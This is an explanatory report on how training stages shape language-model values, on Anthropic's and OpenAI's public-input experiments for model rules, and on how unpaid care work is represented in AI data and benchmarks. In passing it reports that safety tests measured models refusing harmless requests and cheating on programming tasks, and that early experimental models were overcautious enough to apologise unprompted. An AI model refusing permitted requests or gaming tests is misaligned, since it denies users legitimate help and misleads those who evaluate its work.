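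The study also does not identify the text responsible. Meta and Google have not published their pretraining data, so outsiders can't check whether Llama's text contained more about freedom. The companies' models also differ in design and training settings. The experiment shows that the starting model matters, but not how much of its effect is due to the people who wrote its training text.

### Reward models and demographic groups

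*Reward Model Perspectives* applies the survey method to seven older open reward models. Elle, also a co-author of Christian's, had each model score every option in 493 Pew questions and converted the scores into percentages. The study also used ratings from PRISM's participants. How closely the results matched people depended mostly on which model was tested. On PRISM, the models' alignment scores for all participants combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

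The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was much more stable. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation across the seven models was 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders). The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

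This resembles the pattern that Santurkar's team found in base models more than the one in text-davinci-003, which would make sense if reward models inherit opinions from their starting models. But the measure itself may produce part of the pattern, because a model that gives all options similar scores will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. Elle did not train reward models from different starting models, so this study can't show whether they inherit opinions this way.

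Elle also tested whether the models scored stereotyped answers higher than alternatives. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim flee after a bombing, and the possible answers are either man or that nobody can tell. Different reward models showed different stereotypes. Telling the models which group's opinions to favour did not remove their biases.

### Political text and political stances

Ceron's team examined the training text of models whose makers have released their data, including Olmo 3. They had language models label samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the main pretraining mix for Olmo 3, 3.8 percent of documents leaned left and 2.2 percent leaned right. Among the example answers used to train it, only 2.3 percent leaned left, but these outnumbered the right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

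The team then compared stances in the data with stances in the models on eight issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. The correlation was 0.88, and most base models already showed the pattern. This is the closest match between training text and a model's opinions reported in these studies, but it is only a correlation. Different pretraining collections also had very similar stances on these issues, so if a model's opinions match its own training text, they will probably match another model's nearly as well. The correlation therefore can't show that particular documents gave the model its views.

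### The effect of example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) changed the training data. They trained separate copies of four base models from the Llama and Qwen families on two popular collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. At intervals during training, the researchers asked the models 550 questions based on PRISM, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Its labels matched the researchers' on 92 of 100 sampled answers.

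Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change coming in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach political views, but the models picked up the stances in the examples. About 72 percent of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

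Training on standard preference data then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which fits their results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points, better than those on climate change, where one method raised support by 27 points and another by 20. Still, the effect was usually smaller than that of the example answers. The team found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mostly in style and length and took much the same side, which may explain the smaller effect.

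To test this explanation, they used another model to help write 9,453 prompts, each paired with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. Direct preference optimisation now changed the small Llama model's stance substantially. Training it to prefer supportive answers on immigration raised support by 53 points. Training it to prefer opposing answers shifted it only partway towards opposition, because its earlier training had made such answers rare. RLHF with a separate reward model hardly changed the stance in either direction, and weakening the penalty for straying from the starting model allowed larger changes.

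### The starting model and the feedback

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, seem at first to reach a different conclusion. They compared all eight combinations of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. In their test of tact, someone asks a speaker how a cake tasted. The speaker has privately given it between one and five stars, and the model chooses among phrases such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The team used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to informing the listener, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across.

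UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight the models put on informing people. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, increased the weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. But Qwen still put more weight on informing people than Llama did, whichever dataset the team used, and Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may matter more than the feedback or the training method.

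They had started from chat models, which Alibaba and Meta had already trained on their own example answers and feedback. The apparent effect of pretraining may therefore come partly from example answers, so the result doesn't contradict Bhatia and colleagues. Christian's team also started its reward models from chat versions, but it had found the same split in the pretrained versions.

Evidence from commercial models also points to the early stages. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them only on Google's example answers. On safety tests, which measured things like how often a model refuses harmless requests or cheats on a programming task, these models behaved much like the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this, and does not claim that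 the result holds for other companies' models.

However, a trait may not come from identifiable examples. In a later update, Google DeepMind's researchers report that removing examples with an undesirable trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. Other examples may carry the trait less visibly, or it may have come from pretraining.

### Which stage explains what

Pretraining gives a model its first associations and probably some political leaning, and a reward model can keep some of what it learned in pretraining even after training on tens of thousands of human comparisons. The evidence that particular writers are responsible for a model's values is still weak. The filters that remove so much African American English may well change a model's values, but none of these experiments changed the pretraining text while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

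Of the possible influences on the positions a model takes when asked its opinion, and on how firmly it commits to them, example answers are the best supported by evidence. Bhatia's team trained the same base models on different example answers and got different stances. Those models were small by current standards, so Google's result on much larger ones is useful support, even though it concerns safety rather than opinion.

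Preference data can change a model's values when the answers people compare express different values. Answers in the standard datasets seldom differ in this way, so annotators mostly teach a model about style, tact and refusals. This may also help explain why Ali and colleagues found only modest differences between models trained on different groups' ratings.

People who write example answers may therefore have more influence than people who rank answers. OpenAI's contractors wrote the examples for InstructGPT, but a developer that trains on WildChat gets its examples from another company's chatbot, along with whatever positions that company trained the chatbot to take. If people who care for their parents want an assistant to reflect their views on what a daughter owes her father, they would probably achieve more by writing example answers than by choosing between two answers that already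 agree.

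## Public input into the written rules of Claude and ChatGPT

Few people will ever write example answers for an AI company, but many more could help choose the written principles a model uses to judge answers. In 2023 Anthropic's employees chose the principles for Claude, and OpenAI's employees write the Model Spec, which describes how ChatGPT should behave. Each company has asked about a thousand members of the public what its rules should be. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles, and OpenAI changed part of the Model Spec.

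### Recruiting a thousand Americans

Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults were recruited through the survey company PureSpectrum to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. The team could not balance the sample by race with PureSpectrum's tools.

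The team also screened people for some familiarity with AI. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's earlier blog post on the experiment, the team asked people what they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and what news they had read in the last four months. Only those who picked generative AI both times could take part. In pilots without this screening, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements.

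The filter admitted only people who had read about AI and talked about it recently, so at best the sample represents Americans who were already following AI. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the filter was much stricter than that. A woman who had spent the month looking after her father and never mentioned chatbots would have been excluded, even if she had firm views on what an assistant should tell someone in her position.

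Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass. To reduce duplicates, the team required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The team had written 21 statements to start the process, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The others included statements that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech, even when the content might be offensive. Anthropic thinks the team's statements had little effect on the result, since later voters mostly saw other people's statements.

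The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and demands that new principles could not meet, such as reporting crimes. That left 275 statements. Removing duplicates excluded no one's view, but other removals were harder to justify. For example, one participant wanted to keep people with criminal records from using AI. A model's principles could hardly enforce this, but the other participants could have voted on it.

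### How Polis scores agreement across groups

Polis looks for statements that people with different outlooks can accept. It first sorts participants into opinion groups whose members vote alike. For each statement, it then estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree:

estimated agreement = (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes an estimate of one half and keep the first few votes from producing an extreme estimate. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's score, called group-informed consensus. Huang and colleagues call it group-aware consensus.

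Take two opinion groups, one of 80 people and one of 20, in which everyone votes on two statements:

| Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 | 74% | 71/82 × 5/22 = 0.20 |
| 52 | 14 | 66% | 53/82 × 15/22 = 0.44 |

An ordinary vote would rank the statement with 74 percent support above the one with 66 percent, but Polis gives the second more than twice the score of the first because most people in both groups accept it. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, describes this as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority". One vote moves the small group's estimate by about 4.5 percentage points and the large group's by about 1.2, so each member of the small group has more influence.

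In Anthropic's experiment, Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed agreement from about 85 percent of each to reach that score. If everyone in one group agreed, about 72 percent of the other group still had to agree.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic training but calls it a kind of majority rule. That is only partly true, because the formula lets a united opinion group block a statement that most people support. But this protects only groups that Polis identifies from the votes. If carers made up a tenth of each of two opinion groups and rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, agreement would be 90 percent in both groups, and the statement would pass easily with a score of about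 0.81. To block it, the carers would have to vote alike on enough other statements for Polis to make them a separate group.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80 percent support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary significantly with how the software forms the groups.

### From votes to principles

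Anthropic's constitution at the time had 58 principles, in which the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They wanted a constitution of similar length and density because they knew that training worked with a document like that. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the level of agreement a public statement needed for inclusion depend on the length of the company's document.

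The researchers then merged similar statements, combining three about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle. This stopped an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's own constitution, however, repeated ideas and used the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and is not sure it made the right choice.

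Finally, the researchers reworded the statements as instructions for a model that compares answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible and published the data and code so that others could check their choices.

The researchers found that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides and being accessible to people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on preventing bad behaviour. Anthropic had borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public's principles were mostly in participants' own words, though one came from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

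Some proposals failed because too few people supported them, including one against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion and one against AI giving advice. Others divided the two opinion groups, such as a proposal to put the common good above individual preferences and another to put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

An assistant still has to answer questions on which these two statements conflict, even if leaving both out seems fair. When a daughter asks whether to leave her job for her father, the common-good statement might support doing what the family needs, and the liberty statement might support following her own plans. With neither in the constitution, the answer depends more on the model's pretraining and its other feedback, which the participants did not vote on. Selecting statements for consensus gives the public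 the least influence over the questions on which people disagree most.

Huang and colleagues were encouraged that participants disagreed so little, and suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divides. Their polarisation index for each statement is 0 when everyone takes the same side and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The median was 0.25, which means a split of 87.5 to 12.5 percent if nobody passes. But hardly anyone opposes respect or honesty in general, and the team recognises that people can accept a principle and still disagree about how to apply it.

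### How the two models differed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. The pretraining text, the human feedback on helpfulness and the prompts were the same for both. The public therefore influenced the written principles and nothing else. On general tests the models came out much alike:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
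| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by people (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo is a rating calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. A 22-point gap means that people would choose the higher-rated model about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference. Their paper also labels the rating "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't entirely clear which model did better.

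The clearest improvement was on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, particularly for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small.

The public-constitution model matched Americans' answers 2 to 3 percentage points less well on the opinion polls that Santurkar's team had used, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, as its principles on impartiality encouraged it to do. People can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so a model that follows their wishes about its conduct may resemble them less in a survey.

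The same model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. When a user complained about someone with too many items in the express checkout line, it suggested giving others the benefit of the doubt, while the other model declined to judge. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out such differences, so these examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

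Public input may not fully explain the lower bias. The public constitution also differed from Anthropic's in tone, repetition and wording, and employees might have achieved the same result by writing equally firm principles on impartiality. The BBQ questions also leave out the information needed to answer them, which favours a model that readily answers that it can't tell. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have needed to train a third model on a staff-written constitution with the same emphasis on impartiality. The experiment does show that a company can train a usable model on principles the public chose.

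The team also did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such documents, points out that it was still unknown how closely the models followed individual principles. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to use the same prompts for both models, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

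Other training decisions had large effects without changing the constitution. Early versions of both models put so much emphasis on harmlessness that they could respond to "hey" with an apology for their previous answers. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, and found that the weighting mattered far more than they had expected.

Anthropic had not promised to use the public constitution for Claude, but for Claude 3 in March 2024 it added one principle drawn from the project, on respect for disability rights.

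### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before the February 2025 version of its rules, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says these informed some of the changes. In August, OpenAI published a fuller study, *Collective alignment* (2025), whose roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

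The participants reviewed sample answers rather than the Model Spec itself. Each read between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For every prompt, they ranked four answers: three generated to express different opinions and one from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They also explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer.

This design avoids two weaknesses of other studies. The answers took different positions, so a ranking could reveal more than a taste for lists or a friendly tone. People also reacted to specific replies, which can expose disagreements that may not show up when people discuss a principle such as "be respectful". But participants could comment only on subjects OpenAI had picked, whereas Anthropic's participants could propose a rule on any subject, such as caring for a parent.

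To compare participants' rankings with its rules, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent does not directly measure support for the Model Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched participants' preferences for reasons unrelated to the document. The company also acknowledges that another model might interpret the same rules differently.

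OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rule changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher recognised from one conversation that participants would want an assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading every response by hand would be impractical with many more participants.

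The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives details of three:

| Proposal | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Clarified an existing permission |
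| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | Already intended, but needed more research and safeguards |

The change on political content kept the ban on manipulating people by exploiting their individual or demographic characteristics. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications like this one from changes of principle. It also says it is less likely to adopt proposals that would sit higher in its hierarchy of rules, so the public has the least influence on the rules that override all others.

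OpenAI has a good argument for refusing tailored political content. Participants judged individual answers and did not have to consider the effects of campaigns sending millions of personalised messages. Such messages would also affect people who did not take part in the survey. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* forbids users from creating individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one first.

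### Authors and reviewers in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. It replaced a simple list of principles with a document that is also meant to teach the model how to think (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). The constitution lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many other contributors (Askell et al.). The models' contribution is partly circular, since Anthropic had trained earlier versions of Claude on principles its own employees had selected.

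Anthropic also consulted outside experts in fields including law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found fifteen external contributors in the acknowledgements. Two are Catholic clergy: Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology, and Brendan McGuire, a pastor in Los Altos, California, with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics.

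Expert reviewers are better than a vote on short statements at finding contradictions and suggesting cases the authors had not considered. But Anthropic invited these fifteen experts for their knowledge, and they cannot represent the public as a sample might. The list of names also doesn't show which advice the authors accepted.

The new format would make it harder to repeat the 2023 experiment. Willison estimates that the constitution has more than 35,000 tokens. Participants can vote on listed principles one at a time, but each passage in a long argument depends on reasons given elsewhere. Anthropic could still ask the public about disputed passages, or about how Claude should answer particular questions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, asked which outsiders might help shape the constitution and its use, and found that its meaning for the average user was not yet clear.

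OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec an evolving document and says the company is investing in ways to gather public feedback, such as collective alignment. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers and questions based on false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The note does not mention public input. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records a further revision late in 2026, which added guidance on human agency and oversight, removed most of the detailed style rules, and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

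### Who decided at each step

The companies gave participants different kinds of influence:

| Decision | Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | OpenAI's study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, but participants could add statements | OpenAI |
| Whom to ask | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI |
| Which input to set aside | The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone; votes then ranked the rest | OpenAI's researchers and models, which looked for shared preferences |
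| How to word the rules | The researchers | OpenAI's researchers and models |
| Whether the company's product would follow them | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic gave up more control than OpenAI did. An outside organisation handled moderation, and once the researchers had fixed the number of ideas, they selected statements by score, without removing any they disliked. But participants' votes determined the rules of a small research model, while Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude. OpenAI's participants could not decide anything, but their answers led to a change in the rules for ChatGPT, which far more people use than the research model.

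Neither study gave the public authority in Coyne's sense, because neither company had agreed in advance to be bound by the result. Both companies treated participants' answers as evidence of what people wanted and kept the right to disregard them. The criticism that this is consultation without power is therefore correct about who made the final decision. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) likewise notes that authority remains with OpenAI, not the people surveyed.

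This does not mean that the companies should have followed every result. About a thousand English-speaking participants cannot consent for everyone who uses ChatGPT, and 1,002 Americans cannot consent for Claude's users in Bangladesh or Nigeria. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their participants expressed the will of even the American public. If a badly chosen group's vote were binding, the company's unjustified power would only pass to that group.

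Consultation can also be useful without a binding vote. The public's emphasis on disability gave Anthropic a principle it had not stressed enough. OpenAI's participants found that a rule on political content could be misunderstood. Both companies published participants' responses, so outsiders can look for preferences that the researchers overlooked. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their analysis cannot show whether women or poorer people wanted different rules.

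A company could give participants more power without giving them control of the whole document. It could let them suggest questions, set the required level of agreement before anyone votes, and promise to adopt whatever passes within a defined area, such as how an assistant should discuss family duties. It could also show them the final wording. OpenAI did not ask its participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant, although it acknowledges that asking them is the only way to find out.

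## Unpaid care work in web text, benchmarks and model output

A company that wants to know how people think about looking after a parent can survey the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI did about their models' rules. It can also read what carers have written online, or test its models on the work carers do.

Unpaid care work means looking after children or ill, disabled or old people without pay, and doing the housework this requires. Critics often combine three complaints that can each be true without the others: that care is missing from AI data, that models stereotype the people who do it, and that models undervalue it. For example, a model trained on millions of mothers' posts about care might still assume that every carer is a mother. A model that makes no assumptions about a carer's sex might still treat care as a distraction from a career.

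### Who does the work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, reports in *Why measuring unpaid domestic and care work matters* that people do more than 16 billion hours of such work a day. That is about as much as two billion people would do working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Women spend 2.5 times as many hours on unpaid care as men, according to UN Women's *Care work keeps the world running* (2026). The difference starts in childhood. *Invisible Yet Indispensable*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, reports that girls do 160 million more hours of it a day than boys.

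Counting people instead of hours hides much of this gap. In Pakistan, women make up 57 percent of the 117 million people who do some unpaid care or domestic work. But around 60 percent of women spend more than 15 hours a week on domestic tasks, compared with less than 7 percent of men, according to ILO figures reported in Business Recorder's *Women over-represented in nearly all unpaid domestic, care roles*.

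Care also keeps many people out of the labour force, meaning they neither have a job nor are looking for one. ILO (2024) estimates that 748 million people aged 15 and over were in this position in 2023 because of care, 708 million of them women and 40 million men. UN DESA's *Unpaid care work prevents 708 million women from participating* adds that the estimate draws on data from 125 countries and that these people make up a third of everyone outside the labour force. The ILO's figures for 2018 were 606 million women and 41 million men, though the overall rise may partly reflect differences in country coverage. None of these figures includes people who combine care with a job.

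*Invisible Yet Indispensable* and several news reports wrongly state that care keeps 45 percent of working-age women out of the labour force. The figure makes sense only as a share of women outside the labour force. Care keeps 708 million women out, which is nearer a quarter of all women aged 15 and over. If 708 million were 45 percent, the world would have fewer than 1.6 billion women of working age, about half the real number.

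### Why GDP leaves most of it out

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of what a country produces in a year. Countries calculate it using an international standard, the System of National Accounts, which counts goods that a household makes for itself, such as vegetables from its own field, but excludes most services it provides for itself, including cooking, cleaning and care. If a family pays an agency to wash and feed a father, the fee adds to GDP, but GDP does not change if his daughter does the same work, and it falls if she leaves a job to do it.

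Statisticians use this rule because they would otherwise have to invent a price for the daughter's work, which nobody pays for. They would also have to count almost every adult as employed, which would make unemployment figures useless. The ILO has instead developed short sets of questions about how people use their time, which countries can add to their labour force surveys.

Changemakr Asia's *Unpaid Care Keeps 708 Million Women Out of the Workforce* reports UN Women's claim that unpaid care would equal as much as 40 percent of GDP in some countries if it were given a monetary value. Such figures depend heavily on how the care is priced. Suppose a daughter gives up a job paying $40 an hour to provide care that an aide would provide for $17 an hour. Ten hours of her care are worth $400 by the wage she loses and $170 by the cost of replacing her. AI companies face the same difficulty when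 they value their models' work, and they have mostly solved it by using wages.

### Mumsnet's action against OpenAI

In July 2024 Mumsnet, a British website whose users, mostly women, discuss family life and other topics, announced legal action against OpenAI. TechRadar's *Mumsnet is launching a legal complaint against OpenAI for scraping its content* calls it the first such action against the company in the UK. Mumsnet alleged that OpenAI had copied billions of words without permission, and it claimed infringement of copyright and database right and breach of the site's terms of use. It demanded that OpenAI delete all its Mumsnet data and stop using it.

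Mumsnet's founder, Justine Roberts, told the site's users in *Why we're taking legal action against Open AI and other scrapers* (JustineMumsnet, 2024) that Mumsnet had noticed the copying earlier that year and had suggested that OpenAI buy a licence. She argued that most of the web "was written by and for men" and that training models on Mumsnet's 24 years of "female conversation" could help counter the resulting bias. By her account, OpenAI replied that it was more interested in datasets that are not easily accessible online.

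This makes the dispute weaker evidence of demand for carers' writing than it first appears. If Roberts is right, OpenAI wanted the text enough to copy it but not to pay for it. A developer has little reason to buy text it can copy for free, so the market price of such text depends on whether courts forbid the copying. Roberts also wrote that the copying was "presumably" for training, so Mumsnet was inferring how OpenAI had used the posts. Her statement did not mention paying the people who wrote them.

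Roberts put the forum at more than six billion words in July 2024, and ExchangeWire's *The theft of publisher content is a real challenge* (2024) quotes her as saying that users add over 25,000 posts and replies a day. A year later she described the site as "probably the largest corpus of words written by women in English on the internet", according to MAD//Fest's *A Publisher Perspective on AI* (2025). At about four tokens for every three words, six billion words is 8 billion tokens. That equals about 5 percent of the size of C4 but less than 0.1 percent of the training text for Claude Opus 5. The forum could still supply much of a model's training text on particular subjects, such as quarrels with in-laws over childcare.

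Filters might remove a good part of it. C4's list of banned words, for example, would have deleted a page on sex after childbirth.

### The legal position

When Mumsnet went public with its case against OpenAI, The Lawyer's *Harbottles backs Mumsnet in OpenAI clash* described it as a "pre-action dispute", in which the site had written to OpenAI. In England, such a letter normally precedes a court claim. At MAD//Fest in 2025, Mumsnet was still presenting itself as the first British company to launch legal action against OpenAI, but neither side appears to have announced a judgment or a settlement. Other publishers continue to sue AI companies. Canadian publishers have sued Anthropic, according to the headline of *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list at the trade magazine Press Gazette.

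Mumsnet would probably now find it harder to argue in England that ChatGPT is itself an unlawful copy of the forum. In the later case of Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court held that a model is not an "infringing copy", because its parameters neither contain nor reproduce the works it was trained on. A Munich court took the opposite view of song lyrics in OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI for training on nearly 100,000 articles without permission*. Whatever the model contains, scraping the forum could still breach the site's terms or infringe database right, which protects the investment in assembling a collection.

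### Which carers write online

The six billion words on Mumsnet cover more than care. Roberts describes conversations ranging from global politics to fashion. Two of the people who congratulated her on the legal action said they weren't mothers, and one of them had found the site while looking for help with problems at work and repairs at home.

People also tend to start a thread when something has gone wrong. A woman whose brother does half the caring has less reason to ask strangers about it than one whose brother does nothing. A model that learned about family care mainly from such threads might associate it with exhaustion and unfairness, which would be accurate for the people who post but perhaps not for carers in general.

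Many carers will hardly appear in English web text. The 66.7 million women who do unpaid care or domestic work in Pakistan mostly speak Urdu, Punjabi and other languages at home, and computers in Pakistan host hardly any of the pages in C4. Care also takes up time that carers would need for writing. UN Women lists rest and public life among the things women lose to care work. Those with the heaviest duties may therefore write the least, even in a rich country where everyone has a phone.

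Men who care for someone have less reason to join a site with "mum" in its name, and a forum for parents is a less obvious place to discuss a husband's dementia than a toddler's sleep. Male carers and people who care for adults are therefore probably underrepresented there, but nobody has measured this well. To measure it, researchers would have to compare people who post about care with the carers in a time-use survey, by age, sex, country and hours of care. Mumsnet shows that carers' writing is on the web, but models may be learning from a small and unusual part of the world's carers.

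### Paid occupations in GDPval

Benchmarks affect models differently from web text, by telling developers which abilities need work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, introduced OpenAI's test of "economically valuable" work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The name comes from GDP, and the method follows it closely. At each step, OpenAI applied a reasonable-looking rule that also keeps out unpaid care:

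| OpenAI's rule | Why unpaid care fails it |
|---|---|
| Use sectors that produce more than 5 percent of US GDP | GDP leaves out care within the family |
| Within each sector, choose occupations with the highest total wages | Family carers have no wages |
| Choose only occupations in which at least 60 percent of tasks are digital | Washing, lifting and feeding are physical |
| Have tasks written by people with at least four years of professional experience and a record of promotion | Nobody promotes a daughter |
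| Value a task at the hours it takes multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage | There is no wage to multiply by |

To apply the digital rule, the team had GPT-4o classify the tasks listed in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They weighted each task by how relevant, important and frequent it is in the job.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists several care occupations in GDPval, including registered nurses, nurse practitioners and social workers for children, families and schools. It does not list childcare workers or home health aides, so GDPval omits much paid care too. Home health and personal care aides form one of the largest occupations in the United States, which suggests that GDPval's rule on digital work, rather than their total wages, excluded them.

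A test in which models produce documents and spreadsheets can't assess physical care, such as lifting a frail man out of a bath, and developers who want to teach machines such work have turned to film of people doing chores. But unpaid carers also do a great deal of paperwork. They apply for benefits, keep track of medicines, compare care homes and challenge insurers' decisions. A model could attempt all of this on a computer, and the test excludes it only because of its rules about wages and professional experience. OpenAI could add this work by recruiting people who have looked after a relative for several years and asking each to supply a real task with the personal details removed.

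The gaps in a benchmark matter more if developers train on it. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could improve on GDPval, and it did. Such training would follow professionals' standards, because experts in each occupation compared the models' work with other experts' work. Two graders of the same piece agreed 71 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators for InstructGPT. Some of the nurses have surely also cared for their own parents, but OpenAI recruited them for their professional experience.

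OpenAI called GDPval a first version, acknowledged that physical work and communication between people were out of scope, and promised to add more occupations. It never claimed that the benchmark covers everything of value. Predicting the effect of AI on jobs requires a list of jobs. Problems arise when readers take "economically valuable" to mean "valuable", or when a developer uses the score as its general measure of usefulness.

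Later versions of GDPval have not added unpaid work. The machine-learning conference paper by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) still covered 44 occupations in nine sectors. A variant, GDPval-AA, is used in a public ranking of models. Its new edition replaced the single AI judge with a panel of three and raised the limit from 100 to 250 turns per task, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, an online reference entry on systems-analysis.ru. The entry mentions no new occupations.

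*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, in which the data company Snorkel AI adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations to GDPval, for a combined total of 80 occupations. The additions include bioinformatics scientists, environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The new tasks take an expert a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval. But they too come from O*NET, and adding more paid occupations will not cover the unpaid work of a mother at home.

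### Household questions in Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index has the opposite problem. It starts with what people ask Claude, including at home, and the difficulty comes in putting a value on those conversations. For a March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) matched each conversation in a large sample to an O*NET task and valued it at the average hourly wage of the US workers who do that task. A question about how to bathe a father safely would presumably match a home health aide's work and be valued at an aide's wage.

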